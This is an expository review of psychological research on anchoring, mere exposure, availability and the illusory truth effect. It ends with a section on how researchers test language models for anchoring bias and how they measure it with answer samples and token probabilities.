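If anchors work by bringing facts to mind, they should have less influence when those facts do not bear on the estimate. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Some compared the height or width of the gate with 150 metres or 25 metres and then estimated the same dimension. Their estimates averaged 82.5 metres after the high anchor and 30.0 metres after the low one. When students estimated the other dimension instead, the averages were 45.0 and 32.3 metres. The anchors had the same numbers and units in both cases, so the numbers alone cannot explain the difference.

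But each of these averages comes from about four people. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, note that Frederick and Mochon later found anchoring between the gate's height and width in a larger experiment.

A second experiment changed the object instead of the dimension. Students who had compared the Antarctic winter temperature with −20 °C gave higher estimates for the Antarctic than those who had compared it with −50 °C. For Hawaii the order reversed. The −20 °C group averaged 22.3 °C and the −50 °C group 23.3 °C, as if people were judging Hawaii by contrast with the Antarctic they had imagined. A similar reversal occurred for the birth years of Aristotle and Kant. These are small differences among 16 people, so they offer only modest support.

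The third experiment measured response times. People took longer to compare a quantity with a plausible anchor than with an absurd one, but then estimated the quantity faster. This fits the theory, because considering a plausible anchor brings useful facts about the object to mind, whereas people can reject an absurd one without thinking about the object in detail. People who spent longer on a plausible comparison tended to give their estimate faster, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.21).

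*Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) describes more direct evidence from word recognition. People recognised words related to luxury cars faster after comparing car prices with a high anchor. The paper's own experiments tested a less obvious prediction. A high anchor for New York's average annual temperature should bring hot days to mind, but a question about summer does that anyway, so the anchor should affect only estimates for winter. Comparing the annual average with 102 °F did raise estimates for winter but not for summer, and comparing it with −4 °F lowered estimates for summer but not for winter. Accounts based only on the number have difficulty explaining this result.

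Later tests have gone against the theory. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) chose a test they considered a signature of the process, taken from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* rather than from the Brandenburg Gate study. Four experiments with this test found no evidence of selective accessibility, and neither did a fifth that used another method. They also argued that the theoretical basis of some earlier tests was shaky. That weakens the original support for the theory, but it also makes failures on those tests weaker evidence against it.

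Bahník tested the supposed process more directly in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*. After comparing the object with the anchor, participants named an example from the same category as the object. If a high anchor selectively brought high values to mind, the examples should have had high values too, but they showed no bias towards the anchor. However, participants whose examples had higher values gave higher estimates. People seem to use what comes to mind when they estimate, as the theory requires, but the anchor does not seem to determine what comes to mind.

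*Anchoring revisited* suggests that people may instead recall facts that support their own answer to the comparison question. In two studies totaling 184 participants, anchoring appeared when people gave an unexpected answer, such as "higher" for a high anchor. When they gave the expected answer, the effect was weaker or reversed. The central claim of selective accessibility, that people selectively recall facts that fit the anchor, now has little support. Röseler and colleagues describe the theory as falsified, which goes a little too far while the New York result still lacks another explanation.

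### Numeric priming and scale distortion

An anchor may move estimates regardless of what it means. According to the numeric priming account, seeing a number makes it more active in memory, and when people need a numerical answer they consider it as a candidate, wherever it came from. Wilson and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, attention to the number activates it immediately. In the second, proposed by Kahneman and Knetsch, the later question prompts people to look for any number still in short-term memory. In both versions, the number should affect estimates even if people don't compare it with the quantity they are estimating, and a larger number should produce a larger estimate even if it measures something else.

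Wilson and colleagues' findings on copied numbers fit this account but were weak, and later attempts to find incidental anchoring have mostly failed. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* (2021) found no anchoring when a number was shown alone.

Harris and Speekenbrink found the opposite of what numeric priming predicts. Some participants estimated a wolf's weight in pounds, said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than a wolf, and then estimated the giraffe's height in feet. The typical wolf estimate was 100, far above any sensible height for a giraffe in feet, so numeric priming should have raised the height estimates. Instead, thinking about the smaller animal lowered them, to an average of 16.5 feet, compared with 19.8 feet among people who had not thought about the wolf.

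Frederick and Mochon proposed that an anchor distorts the response scale, not the person's idea of the object. After someone considers 5 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems heavier than it otherwise would. If they then estimate a giraffe's weight, they would imagine the same giraffe but choose a smaller number to describe it. The theory predicts that an anchor affects an estimate only if both are on the same scale. Consistent with this, Frederick and Mochon found that estimating a whale's weight in pounds raised later estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but estimating the whale's weight in tons did not.

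Harris and Speekenbrink repeated this experiment with an elephant instead of a whale and added a comparison question for some participants. People who saw no anchor estimated the giraffe's weight at 1,131 pounds on average. Those who first estimated the elephant's weight in tons gave an average of 1,065 pounds, which was not significantly different. But the average was 1,588 pounds among those who also said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant. People might have converted tons to pounds before comparing, so the pound scale could still have become distorted. However, the wolf's weight cannot be converted to the giraffe's height in this way.

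Scale distortion should also be short-lived, because each new number on the scale distorts it again. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people compare the sizes of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, with random numbers of metres between 1 and 1,000. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres separated each anchor from its estimate. Going from the lowest anchor to the highest still raised estimates by about 234 metres. The preceding object's anchor had an effect of about 18 metres, which was not statistically reliable.

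Scale distortion could still explain this result if people recalled each anchor when they made the estimate. Bahník considers the theory a good explanation of sequential effects, where one estimate influences the next, but those effects were very small here. Numeric priming doesn't explain the result any better, because the other numbers should have displaced the anchor from memory.

### Conversational inference

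People expect speakers to be relevant, one of the expectations of cooperation in conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. If asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 900 kilometres, they may assume that the questioner chose a number near the truth and move their estimate closer to 900. On this account, the anchor is a hint, and following it is reasonable unless the questioner is being uncooperative.

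This explanation seems incomplete, because anchors affect estimates even when people can see that nobody chose the number. Bahník made the randomness visible with an on-screen slot machine that had three spinning digits. In an experiment by Harris and Speekenbrink, about two-thirds of the 482 participants started and stopped fast-spinning number wheels, which showed a number slightly above either 100 or 4,000. They said whether a giraffe weighed more or less than that many pounds and then estimated its height. The number affected estimates in both studies, although it had no bearing on the answer.

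Absurd anchors provide another test of whether people take the anchor as a hint, since no cooperative speaker would suggest that the river Elbe is 45,000 kilometres long. Strack and Mussweiler gave participants either that figure or 25 kilometres, and told them that the anchors were random. The Elbe is 1,165 kilometres long, but estimates averaged 10,125 kilometres after the high anchor and 285 after the low one. With fewer than 20 people per anchor, a few wild answers could account for much of this gap, but across all eight questions absurd anchors moved estimates at least as much as plausible ones.

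These results show that anchoring does not require conversational inference, but inference can still add to the effect. That would explain why the meta-analysis described earlier found smaller effects for random numbers. Many experiments encourage such inferences. Röseler and colleagues presented anchors as hints in some studies and as another participant's answer in one, which they acknowledge resembles an experiment on taking advice.

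### Which accounts survive

None of these accounts explains all the evidence. Numeric priming and scale distortion fit it worst, because a comparison can influence an estimate on a different scale and after many other numbers. They probably explain, at most, small effects in special circumstances. Conversational inference remains a partial explanation in experiments where the anchor looks like advice.

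Adjustment is still a viable explanation, but not in the version where people move steadily away from the anchor and run out of time. The resource-rational model doesn't assume that people adjust in only one direction, but its best evidence comes from a game that may not involve ordinary anchoring. Röseler and colleagues' version, in which people adjust back and forth, fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing them, so it needs a new test. The idea from selective accessibility that people base estimates on whatever the comparison made them think about still seems sound, but nobody has shown convincingly how the anchor influences those thoughts.

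Studies with a long delay between comparison and estimate may help to separate the remaining explanations. Bahník cites a study by Mussweiler in which a comparison still affected estimates a week later, and one by Yoon and Fong in which anchors influenced what people would pay for goods after eight weeks. In the second study, people who correctly remembered the anchor were no more affected than those who did not. If people had been adjusting from a remembered number, those who remembered it should have been affected more. For prices, at least, the anchor seems to have most of its effect during the comparison, perhaps because people form an opinion of the item's value then and recall it later. This may not hold for facts such as the length of a river, which people can compare with an anchor without working out an exact figure.

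## Mere exposure and familiarity in people

Anchoring usually takes one encounter with a number, whereas the mere-exposure effect usually takes several encounters with the same thing. Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure is enough by itself to improve a person's attitude to an object. He did not claim that exposure is the only influence, or the strongest. Rewards should also make people like the object more, and pain should make them avoid it.

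Much of the everyday evidence can't show that exposure by itself increases liking. People who work together often come to like one another, but they also cooperate and share successes, so their liking may have little to do with seeing each other often. Zajonc looked for cases of exposure with little else going on, and presented four kinds of evidence. Two were correlations, one between how often a word appears in print and how favourable its meaning is, and the other between a word's frequency and how much people like the thing it names. The other two were experiments in which he controlled how often people saw something, and then asked them either to guess whether it meant something good or to say how much they liked it.

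### Word frequency and liking

In a standard count of printed English from the 1920s and 1930s, "happiness" appears 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times. To see how general this pattern is, Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. Most students chose the more frequent word in 126 of the pairs, or 82 per cent. In another data set, 100 people rated how much they would like a person described by each of 555 adjectives. The correlation between these ratings and the logarithm of the adjective's frequency was 0.83.

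The names of things show the same pattern. Students ranked or rated ten countries, ten cities and ten each of trees, fruits, vegetables and flowers, and the rank correlations between liking and word frequency ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Word frequency is only a proxy for how often people encounter the thing itself. For seven of the vegetables, Zajonc could use farm production instead, and the correlation rose to 0.96. In later work on language models, perplexity is likewise only a proxy for familiarity.

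These correlations cannot show that exposure causes liking. As Zajonc pointed out, people may like roses because there are so many of them, but growers may also plant so many because people like them. The same doubt applies to *BRAND*, a newer database of ratings of commercial brands. *BRAND* reports a correlation of 0.73 between familiarity and liking and treats it as support for the mere-exposure effect. Companies with popular products sell more of them, so people see those brands more often.

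Reverse causation is less plausible for letters of the alphabet, because people don't choose letters for their appearance. Zajonc cites a study that found a correlation of 0.84 between how common letters are and how much people like how they look. Common letters might still share some other attractive feature, such as a simple shape.

The structure of the vocabulary creates another problem. English forms many negative words by adding a prefix to a positive one, as in "unable" or "dishonest", and many of Zajonc's 154 pairs are formed this way. If a language has more negative words than positive ones, the average negative word will be rarer even if people talk about good and bad things equally often. For example, 100 positive words used 230 times each have 23,000 uses in total, and so do 230 negative words used 100 times each. Zajonc's figures fit this explanation. A colleague's students sorted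 a large sample of adjectives and judged about 2.3 times as many to be bad as good, and the preferred words in the 154 pairs were on average 2.3 times as frequent as their opposites.

### Zajonc's experiments

Johnson, Thomson and Frincke had earlier found that people rated nonsense words more favourably after seeing and pronouncing them several times. But each word appeared the same number of times for every participant. "Jandara", for instance, always appeared ten times, so its rating might have reflected its sound. To fix this, Zajonc rotated 12 seven-letter nonsense words among the frequencies, so that each word occurred equally often at every frequency across his 72 participants. He told them that they were learning to pronounce foreign words, and showed each person ten of the words for about two seconds at a time. Two words appeared once, two appeared twice, and the other pairs appeared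 5, 10 and 25 times. The remaining two words did not appear at all.

Zajonc then told people that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or something good. All 12 words received higher ratings from people who had seen them 5, 10 or 25 times than from people who had seen them twice, once or never. If exposure made no difference, the chance of this happening for all 12 words would be 0.5¹², or about 0.00024.

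Pronouncing the words may have affected the ratings, because a word becomes easier to say with practice. In a separate group, words that people found easier to pronounce tended to have better ratings (r = 0.46). Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at. In another experiment, he used yearbook photographs of men and asked people how much they might like each man.

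| Material | Average rating with no exposure | Average rating after 25 exposures | Items rated higher after more exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

The neutral point of each scale is 3, so on average the items went from slightly negative to slightly positive. The experiment with photographs matters most for the hypothesis, because only it tested liking directly. In the other two experiments, people may have reasoned that a word they saw often must be common, and that common words tend to mean pleasant things. The photographs also gave the least uniform result. At least 9 of 12 faces would go the predicted way by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The average difference was highly significant for these 12 faces, but whether it extends to other faces is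 less certain.

In all three experiments, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Going from 1 exposure to 5 therefore raises ratings about as much as going from 5 to 25, because both multiply the total by five. More exposure should hardly change ratings of things that are already very familiar. Someone who has seen a word 1,000 times and sees it ten more times should gain only about 0.4 per cent of what a newcomer gains between the first exposure and the tenth. This may be why Amster and Glasman, whose study Zajonc discusses, found no effect of repetition for ordinary English words.

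### The size and shape of the effect

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis combined 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. That corresponds to a d of about 0.54, a moderate effect that is smaller than the usual anchoring effect.

Liking does not necessarily keep growing. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rose with exposure at first but at a declining rate, consistent with an upside-down U. A quadratic equation describes such a curve:

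liking = a + b × n − c × n²

Here n is the number of exposures, a is liking before any exposure, and b and c are positive. The curve peaks at n = b ÷ (2 × c). If b were 0.06 and c were 0.001, liking would peak at 30 exposures, 0.9 points above its starting level, and return to that level at 60. But Zajonc's logarithmic curve flattens without ever falling, and a quadratic equation fitted to it would also have a negative squared term. That term therefore shows that repetition eventually reduces liking only if the peak falls within the range of exposures that people actually received.

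Montoya and colleagues found the upside-down U for visual stimuli but not for sounds. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, and when people rated the stimuli after seeing them all. The timing of the ratings may matter a good deal. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* contrasts the usual exposure experiment, in which people look first and judge later, with studies in which they judge the same image repeatedly. When people judge repeatedly, their ratings often fall.

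Large, recent experiments suggest that the effect on liking can be much smaller than Bornstein's average. In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website for three experiments. Participants saw two nonsense words or three unknown brands up to 12 times each, and rated how much they liked them on a nine-point scale. On average, the word shown more often scored 0.13 points higher in the first two experiments, and the brand shown more often scored 0.09 points higher in the third. These differences are 0.07 and 0.05 when divided by their spread across participants.

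These results were statistically significant only because the samples were so large. The design may have weakened the effect, since many participants rated the items after another task that showed them all the items many more times. Still, exposure had almost no influence on stated liking in these conditions.

Recent experiments with faces have had mixed results. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference*, 72 people in three groups rated neutral faces, some of which they had seen earlier. Two groups first did different kinds of meditation, and both preferred the faces they had seen (average ratings of 4.60 against 4.28 in one group and 4.64 against 4.26 in the other). The control group, which did not meditate, showed no preference (4.27 against 4.30). This group is the closest to an ordinary exposure experiment, but it was small, so it could easily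 have failed to show a modest effect.

The Psychologist describes another failure to find the mere exposure effect with faces, in either younger or older adults. The researchers argued that their procedure could detect differences in liking, because both age groups preferred younger faces. But the effect of exposure may be smaller than that preference, so the procedure could still have missed it.

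### Exposure without recognition

Suppose someone walks past a poster for a tea called Dovrane every morning. Exposure is the number of times the poster has been in view. Recognition is the ability to identify "Dovrane" in a test as a name seen before. Felt familiarity is the sense of knowing the name, which someone who has never seen the poster can also have if they know a similar name. Processing fluency is the ease of reading the name, which both repetition and large, clear type increase. The mere-exposure effect is the extra liking that comes from seeing the name repeatedly.

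Psychologists disagree about whether exposure can increase liking without recognition. Zajonc says in his later review, *Mere Exposure*, that it can. If so, the liking cannot depend on remembering the exposures. Some researchers expect a larger effect when people are unaware of the exposures, because people who know they have seen something before can attribute its familiarity to the earlier exposure.

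The evidence for this is weaker than the review suggests. In *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, Fox and Burns ran three experiments and found no effect for stimuli that people did not recognise. Van Dessel and colleagues re-examined three earlier papers in which researchers flashed faces or Nepalese signs for 10 to 13 milliseconds, then showed a pattern that prevented people from seeing them consciously. For each test, Van Dessel's team calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. One factor was about 28, but the rest were below 3, which counts as very weak evidence.

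Van Dessel and colleagues' participants saw every item clearly for a full second, but many could not say afterwards which one had appeared more often. In the first two experiments, people who remembered correctly rated the more frequent word 0.19 points higher on average. People who thought both words had appeared equally often, or who thought the less frequent word had appeared more often, showed no significant difference in their ratings. However, the difference between these groups was not significant, so this is only a hint that memory matters.

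Van Dessel and colleagues also measured liking indirectly. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys, and they are taken to prefer a word if they sort faster when it shares a key with pleasant words. The more frequent word had a small advantage on this test (0.15 and 0.18 in two experiments). When they combined these results with those of another indirect test, memory did make a significant difference. People who remembered the frequencies correctly showed an effect, and those who reversed them did not. Those who thought the frequencies were equal showed a weak effect, not clearly different from that of people who remembered correctly. The effect of exposure probably does not require people to remember the frequencies accurately, but these results do not support the idea that exposure works better when people do not notice it.

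### Exposure relative to other things

Most experiments, including Zajonc's, mix items that people see often with items they see rarely. A higher rating might therefore depend on how many times an item appears or on how that number compares with the other items. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) noticed that in older studies, Chinese characters shown nine times were rated lower when other characters appeared more often. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating was 0.77 when the others appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These figures come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

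Mrkva and Van Boven then tested the idea directly with 400 people. The stimuli were Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. One group saw a mixture in which some items appeared once, some three times and some nine times. In the other groups, everything appeared equally often. The average liking, again from −3 to 3, was as follows:

| Number of exposures | Among items with other frequencies | Among items with the same frequency |
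|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Increasing exposures from one to nine raised liking by 0.52 points when people saw some items more often than others, but by only 0.22 points when they saw every item equally often. In the equal-frequency groups, people liked items seen once nearly as much as items seen nine times. The rating task may have contributed to this, because these groups rated two items they had seen alongside six they had not, so even a single exposure set an item apart.

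A further experiment, with 192 people, varied relative and absolute exposure separately. Everyone saw some items nine times. The other items appeared once or three times for some people, and 18 or 27 times for others. People liked items more when they had seen them more often relative to the other items, but the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect.

If the mere-exposure effect depends on relative exposure, a brand's tenth poster should help less on a street where every other brand has 20. Advertisers and politicians often take the effect to mean that more exposure is always better.

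### Why exposure might increase liking

Zajonc's own explanation was that harmless encounters gradually reduce a fear of new things. A young raven, for example, may stare at an unknown object from a high perch for hours before approaching it. To look for such a reaction in people, he recorded changes in the skin's electrical conductance, a sign of arousal, while 15 people watched nonsense words. The response to a word shrank as it was repeated, and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. A word that first appeared late in the series still produced a strong response, so people were not simply getting used to the experiment.

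People and animals also tend to turn towards new things, which seems to contradict the idea that they fear them. Zajonc replied that exploring an object is a way of finding out whether it is dangerous. In a study by Harrison, the items that one group explored most tended to be those that another group liked least, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. Exploration is therefore compatible with wariness, but the correlations do not prove that wariness causes it. A rise in skin conductance would not prove this either, because it occurs with interest as well as with fear.

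The experiments on relative exposure are harder to explain this way. Nine harmless encounters should remove the same amount of wariness whatever else a person has seen, but the same nine exposures produce more liking in one set than in another.

A second family of explanations relies on processing fluency. In one version, people enjoy the ease of processing that repetition brings. In another, they notice the ease, do not realise that repetition caused it, and take it as a sign that they like the item. If the second version is right, repetition should affect other judgments too, and Van Dessel and colleagues cite evidence that it can influence how bright or how typical something seems.

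Fluency can mean ease of reading as well as ease of pronunciation. In a study that Zajonc cites, people chose the more pleasant word from pairs of words that sound alike but are spelled differently. They chose the more common word in 1,836 of 3,132 cases, or 59 per cent. Both words in a pair are equally easy to say, but the common one may have been easier to read.

In six experiments, *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* found that repeated exposure increased people's liking for letters, nonwords and abstract images more when they also rehearsed them mentally. The paper concludes that the usual fluency theory, in which people misinterpret the ease of perception, cannot explain this. A broader theory might, if rehearsal makes an item easier to think about as well as easier to see.

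Another problem comes from the Implicit Association Test that Van Dessel and colleagues used to measure liking. Both words appeared many times during the test, which should have made them almost equally easy to process, yet people still showed a preference for the word from the original exposure phase. Van Dessel and colleagues suggest that people had learned which word was more frequent and inferred something favourable from that, for example that a common thing is probably safe. In earlier studies, they found that just telling people how often an item would appear could influence an indirect measure of liking, even though the item never appeared. Inference alone would not easily explain effects on people who had not noticed the item, but the evidence for such effects is weak.

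Mrkva and Van Boven attribute much of the effect to salience, or how much something stands out from its surroundings. In a mixed series, frequent items attract attention because they keep returning while others do not. When 100 people saw items nine times, three times or not at all, they rated the frequent ones as more salient and more likeable. In a statistical model, salience accounted for about 0.10 points of the effect on liking, and fluency and reduced unease for about 0.03 each. Such a model cannot establish causes, because people who rated an item highly on one question may simply have done the same on the next.

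The experimental evidence is better. Mrkva and Van Boven made one item stand out by showing it in dark grey among light grey ones, or the reverse, and people liked it more even though it had appeared no more often than the others. Salience should also make people's opinions more extreme, so that exposure increases liking for good things more than for bad ones. Earlier studies had found this pattern, and a theory in which exposure simply makes everything more pleasant does not predict it.

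But salience cannot account for the whole effect either. When every item in a series appeared equally often, more exposures did not make the items significantly more salient, yet liking still rose from 0.36 to 0.58. The meta-analyses disagree about experiments that showed only one stimulus at a time. Bornstein found no significant effect in them, as the salience theory predicts, while Montoya and colleagues found their curve in experiments of both kinds. Relative exposure clearly matters, but the number of exposures probably has some influence of its own, which fluency or reduced wariness could explain. A relative effect is also compatible with fluency because, as Mrkva and Van Boven acknowledge, people may judge how easy something is to process by comparing it with what else they have just seen.

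### Familiar ideas at work

Most of these experiments used items that nobody had a reason to like or dislike. Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023), in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, studied the choice of which new ideas a company should pursue. In their first study, 210 engineers and marketing staff at a large car manufacturer read ten ideas of about 50 words each. They rated each idea, and their familiarity with it, on five-point scales.

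The analysis allowed for some employees being more generous than others and some ideas being better than others. Each additional point of familiarity went with a rating about 0.20 points higher, so an employee who knew an idea very well would typically rate it about 0.8 points higher than one who did not know it at all. This correlation with felt familiarity does not show that exposure raised the ratings. Employees may have known an idea because they had heard good arguments for it, or called it familiar because it agreed with what they already thought.

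Immediately afterwards, the same employees rated one of the ten ideas, chosen at random, a second time. Its average rating for value rose from 2.59 to 3.57. Because the choice was random, it is unlikely that the ratings rose only because the first ones were unusually low. But no comparison group rated a new idea at that point, so employees might simply have become more generous. They may also have taken the second question as a hint that the idea was important, just as people may take an anchor as a hint. The rise of nearly a full point after a single repetition is much larger than the effects in most laboratory studies, so one of these explanations probably accounts for part of it.

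Greul and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment with 283 students, randomly assigning which ideas became familiar, and again found that participants rated familiar ideas more highly. This is the strongest of the three studies because random assignment rules out the possibility that people already knew the better ideas.

The effect is a bias only when there is a correct judgment to compare against. There is no correct amount of liking for a nonsense word, so a person who likes one more after seeing it 25 times has not made an error. But an idea's value to a company does not depend on whether the person judging it has read it before. If an employee rates an idea higher only because they happened to see it earlier, the higher rating is an error. If they know the idea from working on it, the higher rating may reflect real knowledge.

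### Availability and the illusory truth effect

Familiarity can also distort judgments unrelated to liking. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people heard a list of well-known men and women and judged whether it contained more men or more women. The men were more famous in some lists and the women in others. People tended to wrongly judge that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous.

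Tversky and Kahneman explained this by availability, a heuristic in which people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Famous names are easier to recall, so they seem to make up more of the list than they do. This familiarity is fame acquired before the experiment, and it biases an estimate of frequency, whereas in Zajonc's experiments familiarity comes from repetition in the laboratory and changes an attitude. The estimate also has a correct answer, which anyone can find by counting the names.

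The person who passes the Dovrane poster every morning would be relying on availability if they guessed that Dovrane was a best-selling tea because its name came to mind first. They could make this mistake while disliking the tea, or like the name more without an opinion about its sales.

Repetition can also make a statement seem truer, which is called the illusory truth effect. People who have read on the poster that Dovrane grows above 2,000 metres will tend to believe the claim more when they see it again. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* recounts that Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the effect by asking people to rate trivia statements in several sessions. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

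The usual explanation for why repeated claims seem truer resembles the fluency theory of mere exposure. According to *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, repetition makes a claim easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The two effects may therefore have a common cause, but they involve different judgments, since a person can come to believe a repeated claim about a danger without liking it any better.

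Recent replications of the illusory truth effect have been more consistent than those of mere exposure with faces. In two experiments, *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that people were more inclined to believe claims they had met once before. The increase was similar for claims by climate scientists, claims by climate sceptics and unrelated claims about the weather, although the participants accepted climate science. In two preregistered experiments, *True and Moral by Repetition* found that one more exposure made positive stereotypes seem truer, even though participants had presumably met them many times before. On Zajonc's logarithmic curve, by contrast, one more exposure to something so familiar should add almost nothing to liking.

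Repetition can also soften moral judgments. In the same experiments, people thought it less wrong to apply a repeated stereotype to a new member of the group. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, conceptually replicated the related finding that people condemn false news less after repeated exposure to it. People can condemn the news less without liking or believing it more, so the name "mere-exposure effect" does not cover this result either.

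## Anchored estimates in language models

Researchers usually test language models for anchoring by sending them the two questions from the human experiment as messages. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models questions such as how many fjords Norway has. The first message asked whether the number was higher or lower than 2,500, and the model could reply only "Higher" or "Lower". The next message repeated the question and asked for a figure. A shorter format omitted the comparison and put an unrelated number before the question. For example, the model was told that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then asked what a pelican weighs in kilograms.

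In one respect, models are easier to test than people. Someone who has seen the high anchor cannot forget it and start again with the low one, so experimenters need separate groups. A model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last, so researchers can ask it the same question hundreds of times with a high anchor, a low anchor or none. The answers vary because the choice of tokens is partly random. A hundred answers from one model to one question show precisely how that model responds to that wording, but they show little about other wordings and are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people.

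Researchers can compare a model's answers or, if they have access to the token probabilities, the probability of every possible answer. Suppose a model can answer only 10, 30 or 65 per cent. After a low anchor, the probabilities of these answers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the expected value, the average weighted by probability, is 31 per cent. After a high anchor, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the expected value is 42 per cent, 11 points higher. The most probable answer is 30 per cent in both cases, so a program that always picks the most probable answer would give the same figure both times.

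*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested several models in a pricing scenario. The anchoring index was 13.12 per cent for GPT-4o and 5.67 per cent for GPT-4.5, while each of the other models gave the same answer every time. Those models may have been unaffected by the anchors, or the anchors may have changed the probabilities of different answers without changing which was most probable.

Some early tests used prompts that came close to asking the model to use the anchor. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) presented numbers as hints that "may or may not be relevant" and asked for an educated guess based on the information provided. They found anchoring in OpenAI models, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hints removed it. However, a person given the same instructions might also reasonably give the hints some weight.

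### Results from older models

Huang and colleagues' test set has 60 questions in the two-message format and 40 with an unrelated number. They put each question to 11 models, usually 100 times per condition. In the two-message format, they counted a question as anchored if answers differed significantly between the high and low anchors and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For unrelated numbers, answers with and without the number had to differ significantly, and by more than 20 per cent on average. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen3-235B, a large model that reasons before it answers, to 60.5 per cent for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. GPT-4o's share was 27.3 per cent.

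The average index ranged from 0.28 to 0.62. Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for people, which would put five of the models below people and two slightly above. But the averages probably overstate anchoring. The researchers ignored the sign of the index, so a question where the high anchor lowered the answers raised the average instead of reducing it. They also ignored direction when measuring the effect of unrelated numbers, and that measure includes random variation between answers. A model that answered 8 or 12 kilograms at random, with or without the slot machine, would show an average change of about 21 per cent. The significance test should stop most such questions from counting as anchored, but it does not correct the averages.

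Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, worked with probabilities instead. The prompts followed the wheel-of-fortune experiment but asked about other groups of countries in the United Nations, such as Asian or French-speaking ones. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of each of the 101 answers from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, and took the expected value. The anchors were 10 and 65, or another pair 55 points apart. Five questions, each with two pairs of anchors, gave ten comparisons per model.

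| Model | Smallest shift (percentage points) | Largest shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −5.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 11.6 | 35.7 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 13.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-2 | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Phi-2 | 1.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.3 | 10.6 |

The higher anchor raised the expected value in 58 of the 60 comparisons. But these models are small and old, and some of their answers are barely estimates. After an anchor of 65, Llama-2's expected value was within four points of 65 on all five questions, which suggests that it mostly repeated the number. GPT-2 was already close to guessing blindly at the South American share of UN members. Its expected value rose from 45 to 57 per cent, while the true figure is about 6 per cent (12 of 193).

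Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor contributes to each answer's log-probability. The method divides the prompt into four parts: the opening scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. The three parts other than the anchor can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The researcher adds the anchor to each combination and records how much the log-probability of an answer changes. The average of the eight changes is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power.

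For GPT-Neo, the higher anchor raised the expected value in all ten comparisons, but its average Banzhaf value was lower than the low anchor's in eight of them. This is probably because Valencia-Clavijo averaged over all 101 answers, which measures whether an anchor makes percentages in general more probable rather than whether it favours high ones. A combined sensitivity score that includes this average ranks GPT-Neo last of the six models, but the changes in expected value are a better guide to anchoring.

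### Famous questions and other controls

The texts used to train language models describe the classic anchoring experiments, so a model may reproduce a published result from memory. Valencia-Clavijo therefore used the original question about African countries only as a check and left it out of the totals. That question produced the largest shift of any in Llama-2, at 62.8 points, but the smallest in Falcon, so being well known did not consistently increase the effect. Still, a question about Asian countries is so similar to the original that a model might respond to both in the same way.

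Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI has released for anyone to run. One set of questions used textbook facts and another used invented commodities. Some prompts announced a study of anchoring bias, and others presented an ordinary estimation task. Announcing the study made little difference to anchoring, although a similar announcement had a large effect in a classic conformity experiment. The kind of question made a much bigger difference, with a median anchoring index of exactly zero for textbook facts and close to 1 for invented commodities.

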